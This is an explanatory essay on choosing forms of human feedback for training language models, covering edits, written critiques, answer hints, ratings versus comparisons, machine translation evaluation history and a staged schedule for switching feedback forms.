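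Jeong and colleagues tested this on hospital summaries. Because real edits weren't publicly available, they had GPT-5.5 revise drafts by three small models to match doctors' summaries. Training on all the edits made the models cover more of what doctors considered important, but made their claims less reliable. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a 1-to-5 scale. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 to find and undo the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the benefit with little or no loss of accuracy.

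Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten patients. For eight of them, the original model's summary was better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the original model's for nine of the ten.

Edits may also be superficial. An editor given a very poor essay may correct the spelling and leave the argument alone, so the resulting pair trains the model on spelling. A developer can ask editors to fix the most serious fault first and to start again if nothing in the draft is worth keeping.

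### Written comments

A comment can identify a fault without fixing it. "The program checks each doctor's hours but never checks for double bookings" takes seconds to write and may be much easier than repairing the code. The model then has to turn the comment into a better output.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early way to train a model on written comments. The model receives its first output and a comment on it, then writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the researchers fine-tune the model to produce the chosen revisions when given only the original task.

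This only works if the model can use the comment. The same paper tested whether models could remove specified offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, while versions with 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion succeeded 1.0%, 1.1% and 8.7% of the time. Small models follow instructions much better now, but a model may still fail to act on a comment about a task far beyond its ability. A developer can check for this by comparing revisions made with and without the comment.

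*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) develops the idea further. Let *x*₀ be the task, *x*₁ the task together with a first attempt and a critique, and *y* the revision that the model writes after seeing *x*₁. Training increases the average of

*A*(*x*₀, *y*) × π(*y* | *x*₀) / π_ref(*y* | *x*₁)

where *A* measures how good the revision is and π(*y* | *x*₀) is the chance that the model would write it as a first answer. The method therefore makes good revisions more likely when nobody supplies a critique.

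The denominator, π_ref, determines how much a rare revision counts. Suppose the model writes a good program one time in ten after the critique, but one time in a million without it. If π_ref is the model's chance of writing the program after the critique, the program gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. On average, the update is then the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts, which almost never produce the program. If π_ref is instead the chance without the critique, computed from a frozen copy of the model, the weight starts at 1 and a good revision counts as much as a demonstration would. The second choice changes the model faster but also gives full weight to any revision wrongly scored as good.

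### Giving the answer as a hint

When every attempt at a question fails, a developer who knows the right answer can reveal it and ask the model to explain how to reach it. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this method with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

1. The model reasons through each question and gives an answer.
2. For each wrong answer, the model receives the correct one and writes new reasoning that leads to it.
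3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning that reached a correct answer. They leave the hints out, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The improved model tries the questions again, and the cycle repeats.

The judge is an answer key. Unlike training with part of a worked solution, this method requires people to write only a few initial examples of reasoning.

The hints helped most when the model could do almost nothing unaided. At first, it added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and nearly always failed with longer ones. After one round of training with hints, it got 32% of two-digit sums right. The hints also let it learn several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next.

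| Training | Common-sense questions | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples, no fine-tuning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

In mathematics, giving the model the correct answer as a hint added usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions. Knowing the answer doesn't help a model that can't work out any way to reach it. GPT-2, an even weaker model, couldn't get started on arithmetic.

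Bad reasoning can also pass a check against an answer key. The common-sense questions had five options, so a guess was right about a fifth of the time. A model shown the answer as a hint may write an argument that only restates it, such as saying the answer is a castle because the question describes a castle. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied attempts instead of giving hints. This produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the trained models were worse.

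The critique-based method from 2026 extends the same principle to tasks that have no single answer to reveal, such as writing an essay or a timetable program. Instead of the answer, the model gets a critique of what is wrong with its attempt. Both methods give the model extra information, keep the good outputs that result, and train it to do the same without that information.

### Six forms of feedback compared

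Few studies test many forms of feedback on the same tasks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. It simulated all the feedback using the true reward or expert policies.

| Form | What the learner received |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
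| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert policy |
| Correction | An expert's better continuation from the same starting point |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups |

The researchers trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 examples of each form of feedback, then trained new policies on each model's scores. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally produced the best policies, but demonstrations worked best for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Other forms matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some forms led to policies that performed as well as the experts. In others, including Swimmer, every form produced policies that fell well short of those trained on the true reward.

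A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how useful it was. Reward models trained on demonstrations agreed less with the true reward than most others, yet they trained a simulated humanoid to behave nearly as well as an expert. A reward model may be able to teach the humanoid to walk if it can tell expert movement from random movement, even if it doesn't score everything in between correctly.

Averaging the six reward models did as well as the best single form of feedback for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but no better than the typical form for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Adding errors to the feedback affected descriptions least. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips.

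Some of these forms of feedback were easy to simulate but would be much harder for people to provide. A person can say that leaning backwards is bad for a walking robot, but would struggle to assign accurate average rewards to 10,000 groups of situations and actions. The simulation also added comparable amounts of noise to every form, whereas real people may compare two clips easily but demonstrate badly, which could change the ranking. The clips came from policies at many stages of training, so the learner saw good behaviour as well as bad.

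## How should the form of feedback change as the model improves?

Researchers disagree about which form of feedback suits which stage of training. Christiano expected comparisons to help most early on, when every output is bad and gets the lowest rating. In October 2026, Goldberger and Rudi proposed starting with ratings instead in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, because comparing two bad candidates reveals little about which candidates are best. They switch to comparisons once a few candidates are ahead of the rest.

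### Ratings first, then comparisons among the leaders

Goldberger and Rudi consider someone who has to pick the *k* best candidates from a fixed pool, such as job applicants or product ideas, with a limited budget for human judgments. Each candidate has a latent quality *q*. Judges can give one candidate a thumbs up or down, or they can compare two:

P(thumbs up for A) = Φ(β₀ [*q*(A) − *t*])

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(β₁ [*q*(A) − *q*(B)])

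Here *t* is the rater's threshold, and β₀ and β₁ measure the accuracy of the two kinds of judgment. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is close in shape to the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is to minimise the *shortfall*, which is the total quality of the true best *k* candidates minus the total quality of the *k* selected.

An algorithm chooses the judgments one at a time:

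1. It estimates every candidate's quality from the judgments so far, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
2. It sets a cut-off that *k* candidates should exceed on average.
3. It calculates how far each selected candidate can be expected to fall below the cut-off, and how far each of the others can be expected to rise above it.
4. It picks the rating or comparison that should reduce the total of these expected errors most per unit of cost.
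5. Near the end of the budget, it values a judgment only by how much it could improve the selection immediately.

Suppose the cut-off is 5 and every estimate has a standard deviation of 2. A rejected candidate with an estimated quality of 4 has an expected error of 0.40, while one at −2 has an expected error of 0.0001. Comparing the candidate at −2 with one at −3 is therefore almost useless to the algorithm. Most random pairs would be of this kind, since 703 of the 780 possible pairs among 40 candidates include neither of the best two.

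Goldberger and Rudi tested the algorithm on simulated judges whose ratings were right 75% of the time and whose comparisons were right 85% of the time. The budget was enough for four ratings per candidate. In an example with 40 candidates, the algorithm used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, then compared candidates near the cut-off. Across all the settings, ratings alone left a shortfall 1.3 to 16 times as large as the mixture of ratings and comparisons did.

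The benefit of starting with ratings depended on how much of the budget each comparison used. When a comparison used as much as two ratings, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture of ratings and comparisons. When it used as much as three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% with the mixture. A version that had to spend exactly half the budget on ratings before making any comparisons usually did somewhat worse than the flexible one, by up to 29%.

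Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, also used ratings to find the items likely to be best and then compared mainly those, again with synthetic data. In one experiment, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, and errors about the best items counted most. With the largest budget, the correlation between estimated and true quality, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Mixtures that spent anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well. When the two formats cost the same and every item counted equally, mixing them didn't help.

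### Bad for the pool or bad for the user

These results conflict less with Christiano's view than they seem to. In Goldberger and Rudi's problem, a candidate is bad if it is worse than the rest of the pool. Early in training, an output is bad because no user would accept it, but a pool of such outputs still has a best and a worst.

Ratings work well at the start of the simulations because the threshold lies in the middle of the pool, so half the candidates deserve a thumbs up. If the threshold were five standard deviations above the pool's average, spending the whole budget on 160 ratings of the 40 candidates would have only about a 3% chance of producing even one thumbs up, given the simulated raters' accuracy. In that case, an algorithm that weighs information against cost should start with comparisons. Alternatively, the developer could lower the threshold, by asking whether a timetable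 program starts at all, and start with ratings as Goldberger and Rudi recommend.

Hiring also has a different purpose from collecting feedback. Someone hiring two people can forget the other 38 applicants, but preference optimization needs a rejected response as well as a chosen one, and the quality of both affects what the model learns. The model also produces new outputs after each round of training, so identifying exactly which current output is best matters less than learning what makes one poor output better than another.

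Some decisions during training, like hiring, involve picking a few candidates from many. A developer might choose two of 40 failed programs for an expert to repair, or a few of many attempts for the model to imitate. Rating all the attempts and then comparing the highest-rated ones suits these decisions, if the ratings differ enough to tell the attempts apart.

The time a comparison takes also depends on how a developer organises the work. Suppose a judge needs five minutes to read a program and ten seconds to record each verdict. Reading and rating eight programs takes about 41 minutes. Comparing all 28 pairs afterwards adds less than five minutes if the judge remembers the programs well enough. Fageot and colleagues make the same point about long videos and books, for which most of the effort goes into studying the item. If the developer gives each pair to a new judge, that judge has to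 read both programs first.

### Collecting both kinds of judgment

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, human annotators rated two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness. They then recorded which response was slightly better, better or much better, unless they considered neither valid. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This figure covers pairs at every level of quality, so it could be higher or lower for pairs in which both responses got a 1.

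The researchers used these judgments to train reward models from Llama 3.1 70B. The version that took account of the strength of preferences minimised

−*m* log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

where *r* is the reward model's score, σ is the logistic function, and *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

| Training data for the reward model | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
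|---|---|
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The gain from combining ratings with comparisons was small, and with 2,985 test questions some of it could be due to chance. The model trained on ratings also gave scores that were easier to interpret, because they usually stayed between 0 and 4 and had a fixed meaning. Scores from the best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be interpreted only by comparison with scores for other responses to the same prompt.

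A slider can record the strength of a preference more finely. In the study by Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, people watched a robot serve a drink in two ways and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The researchers assumed that a person without errors would place the slider at

position = gap in quality / (α × largest possible gap)

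up to a limit of 1 in either direction. The constant α sets how large a gap has to be before the person moves the slider all the way.

In simulations, the slider helped the robot learn preferences faster than a three-way choice of "A", "B" or "about equal". Two studies with 18 and 14 people had mixed results. After ten questions, the slider's data predicted people's later answers significantly better. But people did not significantly prefer the behaviour the robot learned from it, and they found the slider slightly harder to use.

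The formula also suggests that a slider may miss small differences between poor outputs. If two failures differ by 5% of the largest possible gap and α is 1, a person should move the slider to only 0.05. That is smaller than the study's slider steps of 0.1 and the random error of 0.35 that the researchers assumed in people's placements. A developer could make small differences visible by setting the end of the slider to the largest difference among the current outputs, but would then have to rescale the answers before pooling them with later ones.

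### Putting the judgments on one scale

One statistical model can combine ratings and comparisons of the same outputs. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) assumes that both reflect one latent quality and that ratings are linearly related to it, apart from noise. The model also estimates *c*, the ratio of the noise in ratings to the noise in comparisons. If *c* doubles, the developer needs four times as many ratings for the same precision.

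Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest running a small pilot in both formats, then using ratings if *c* is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. When people judged images and videos, *c* was 1.24 for a large image collection and 1.5 for compressed video. People also compared the images faster than they rated them, taking 3.4 seconds per comparison and 7.7 per rating, although comparisons cost two or three times as much as ratings in Goldberger and Rudi's simulations. In Shah and colleagues' data from online workers, *c* was above 1 for the pitch of piano notes but below 1 for the other tasks with known answers that they analysed.

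This rule assumes that ratings rise in a straight line with quality, which fails at the bottom of the scale. In the image data, ratings and comparisons followed a straight line except for a few of the worst images, which comparisons placed lower than ratings did. The researchers didn't consider this enough evidence to abandon the straight line, but it is what one would expect if raters had no lower marks to give.

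*LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) adapts the method to the Bradley-Terry model for judging compressed video. Grant panels have a similar problem when reviewers both score and rank proposals. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) combines scores and rankings without converting either into the other. But according to *Modeling Preferences* (2023), that model can't use pairwise comparisons or handle reviewers who see different proposals, and both are common in AI training.

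A design from image research may suit a changing model better. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), people first rated images and then compared only the pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. The analysis treats equal ratings as half a vote for each image, and the comparisons change the order only within a rating category. It also sets the zero point of the combined scale at the latent quality of an undistorted reference image.

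If this design were applied to AI outputs, the mix of ratings and comparisons would change as the ratings spread out. If eight timetable programs all get a 1, all 28 pairs are tied and need comparing. If a later batch gets two 3s, three 2s and three 1s, only 7 pairs are tied. The developer wouldn't have to decide in advance when to move from comparisons to ratings. The image study didn't train a model, though, so it doesn't show whether a model would train better on such data.

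### What happened in machine translation

People have judged machine translations for six decades, as they improved from crude to nearly as good as human work. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) traces formal evaluation back to the ALPAC report of 1966, which measured how intelligible and faithful translations were. Evaluators have changed formats several times since then, often for reasons unrelated to translation quality.

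In the 1990s, evaluators for the US research agency DARPA rated translations from 1 to 5 on fluency and on adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning came through. According to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), the labels were vague, with a 3 standing for "much meaning" on adequacy and "non-native English" on fluency. *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) describes similar five-point scales from the Linguistic Data Consortium that came into wide use. WMT, then an annual workshop, adopted five-point scales for its first evaluation in 2006.

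WMT soon moved to ranking, in which a judge put up to five translations in order. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) explains that people had struggled to distinguish "most meaning" from "much meaning". *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) adds that organisers wanted judges to agree more with one another and be more consistent in their own judgments. Translations were still often poor, but WMT made the change because the grades were unclear, not because most translations were getting the lowest one.

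From 2016, WMT used *direct assessment*, in which judges score each translation from 0 to 100. *Consistent Human Evaluation* attributes this change to the number of comparisons ranking required, which grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs and 20 make 190). Ranking also hadn't shown how much two translations differed, and better translations were again not the reason for the change.

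Improving quality did drive the next change. As systems got better, direct assessment mistakenly ranked high-quality human translations below machine output, according to *Enhancing Human Evaluation*. In 2021, WMT's task for testing automatic metrics adopted MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark each error and classify its type and severity. This takes longer than giving a score, and annotators often disagree about where an error begins and how serious it is. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) therefore proposed marking errors and their severity, but not their type, and then giving an overall score. On English–German translations, this was faster and cheaper than MQM and equally useful for ranking systems, so the motive for this later change was mostly cost.

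The latest proposal is also a response to better translations. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that standard methods miss the subtle errors of systems that translate nearly as well as people. Their method, RATE, uses five severity levels instead of two and scores accuracy and fluency separately. They tested it on English–Russian translations by seven leading systems and a human.

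| Judges and method | Typical time per passage | Errors found per passage | Groups of systems told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT judges, error spans | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house evaluators, error spans | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The WMT judges' scores left seven of the eight in one group, with no significant differences between them. Better-qualified evaluators took more time with almost the same method and distinguished six groups. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the method. If a developer's ratings all cluster near the top, using better judges and giving them more time might therefore help more than changing the scale.

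### A schedule with measurable triggers

A developer can decide when to change the form of feedback by measuring how much useful information the current form still provides. For example, before each round of training, judges could compare 200 pairs of outputs, with both outputs in a pair written for the same task. They could answer "about the same", and they would also mark whether each output is acceptable. Some days later, they would judge a sample of the pairs again, with the two outputs in the opposite order. Separately, the developer would sample eight attempts at each of many tasks and count the tasks with at least one success and one failure.

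| Stage | Main feedback | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judges can't tell outputs apart | Demonstrations, more varied outputs or easier tasks | Fewer than half the pairs are ties, and judges repeat at least 62% of their choices |
| 2. Outputs differ, but almost none are acceptable | Comparisons between failures, with a "both are bad" label | "Both are bad" falls to about 80% of pairs, and half the groups are mixed |
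| 3. Some outputs are acceptable | Ratings or automatic checks on every output, and comparisons between outputs with equal marks | Fewer than half the groups are mixed because most attempts succeed |
| 4. Nearly all outputs are acceptable | Comparisons among the best outputs, marked errors and expert judges | The developer introduces harder tasks |

Experiments support the remedies in stage 1. Demonstrations helped Atari agents and language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and exploration helped simulated robots with scripted teachers. The limit on ties is a judgment about cost. A developer has to buy two comparisons for each usable preference when half the pairs are ties, and ten when 90% are ties.

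The 62% limit on repeated choices is roughly how often a judge who is right 75% of the time would make the same choice twice, if errors on separate days are independent. A judge who guesses would do so 50% of the time, and would reach at least 62 agreements on 100 repeated pairs only about 1% of the time. A judge who always prefers the more polished of two failed outputs would also pass, so the developer still needs some pairs whose true order is known.

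For stage 2, the evidence that a model can learn from comparisons of failures comes from people judging simulated robots and from AI judges and automatic measures for text. The rule for when to leave this stage is an inference. If a share *a* of outputs is acceptable and outputs are independent, both outputs in a pair are bad with probability (1 − *a*)². When 10% of outputs are acceptable, 81% of pairs should get the "both are bad" label, and 57% of groups of eight should contain both acceptable and bad outputs. At that point, right-or-wrong scores start to teach the model something on most tasks.

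The developer needs both measurements because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is still 10%, and "both are bad" rises only to 82%, but the share of mixed groups falls to 42%. The model is ready for stage 3 on the first half of the tasks but should stay in stage 2 on the rest, so it makes sense to apply the schedule to each kind of task separately. A leading model in 2026 might be in stage 4 for short programs and in stage 2 only for the longest projects.

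The "both are bad" share can also stay high because judges have become stricter. The developer can check this by having them judge some pairs from earlier rounds again. With 200 pairs, a share near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points. Waiting for two rounds in a row below the limit would prevent most changes in the form of feedback that are due to chance.

In stage 3, experiments support training on scores from mixed groups, meaning those with both successes and failures, but only the image study supports comparing outputs with equal marks. The calculation that shows when to enter stage 3 also shows when to leave it, because mixed groups become rare again when most attempts succeed. With eight attempts per task, fewer than half the groups are mixed once the success rate passes about 92%. The evidence for stage 4 comes from tournaments in which an AI compared good outputs, and from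 professional translators, whose marks distinguished between systems but were not used to train them.

No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the best thresholds for switching may vary with the task and the cost of each judgment. A developer near a threshold can split the next round's budget between the current form of feedback and the next one, train a copy of the model on each, and have judges who took no part in the training compare the results. If the copies do equally well, the cheaper form is the better choice.
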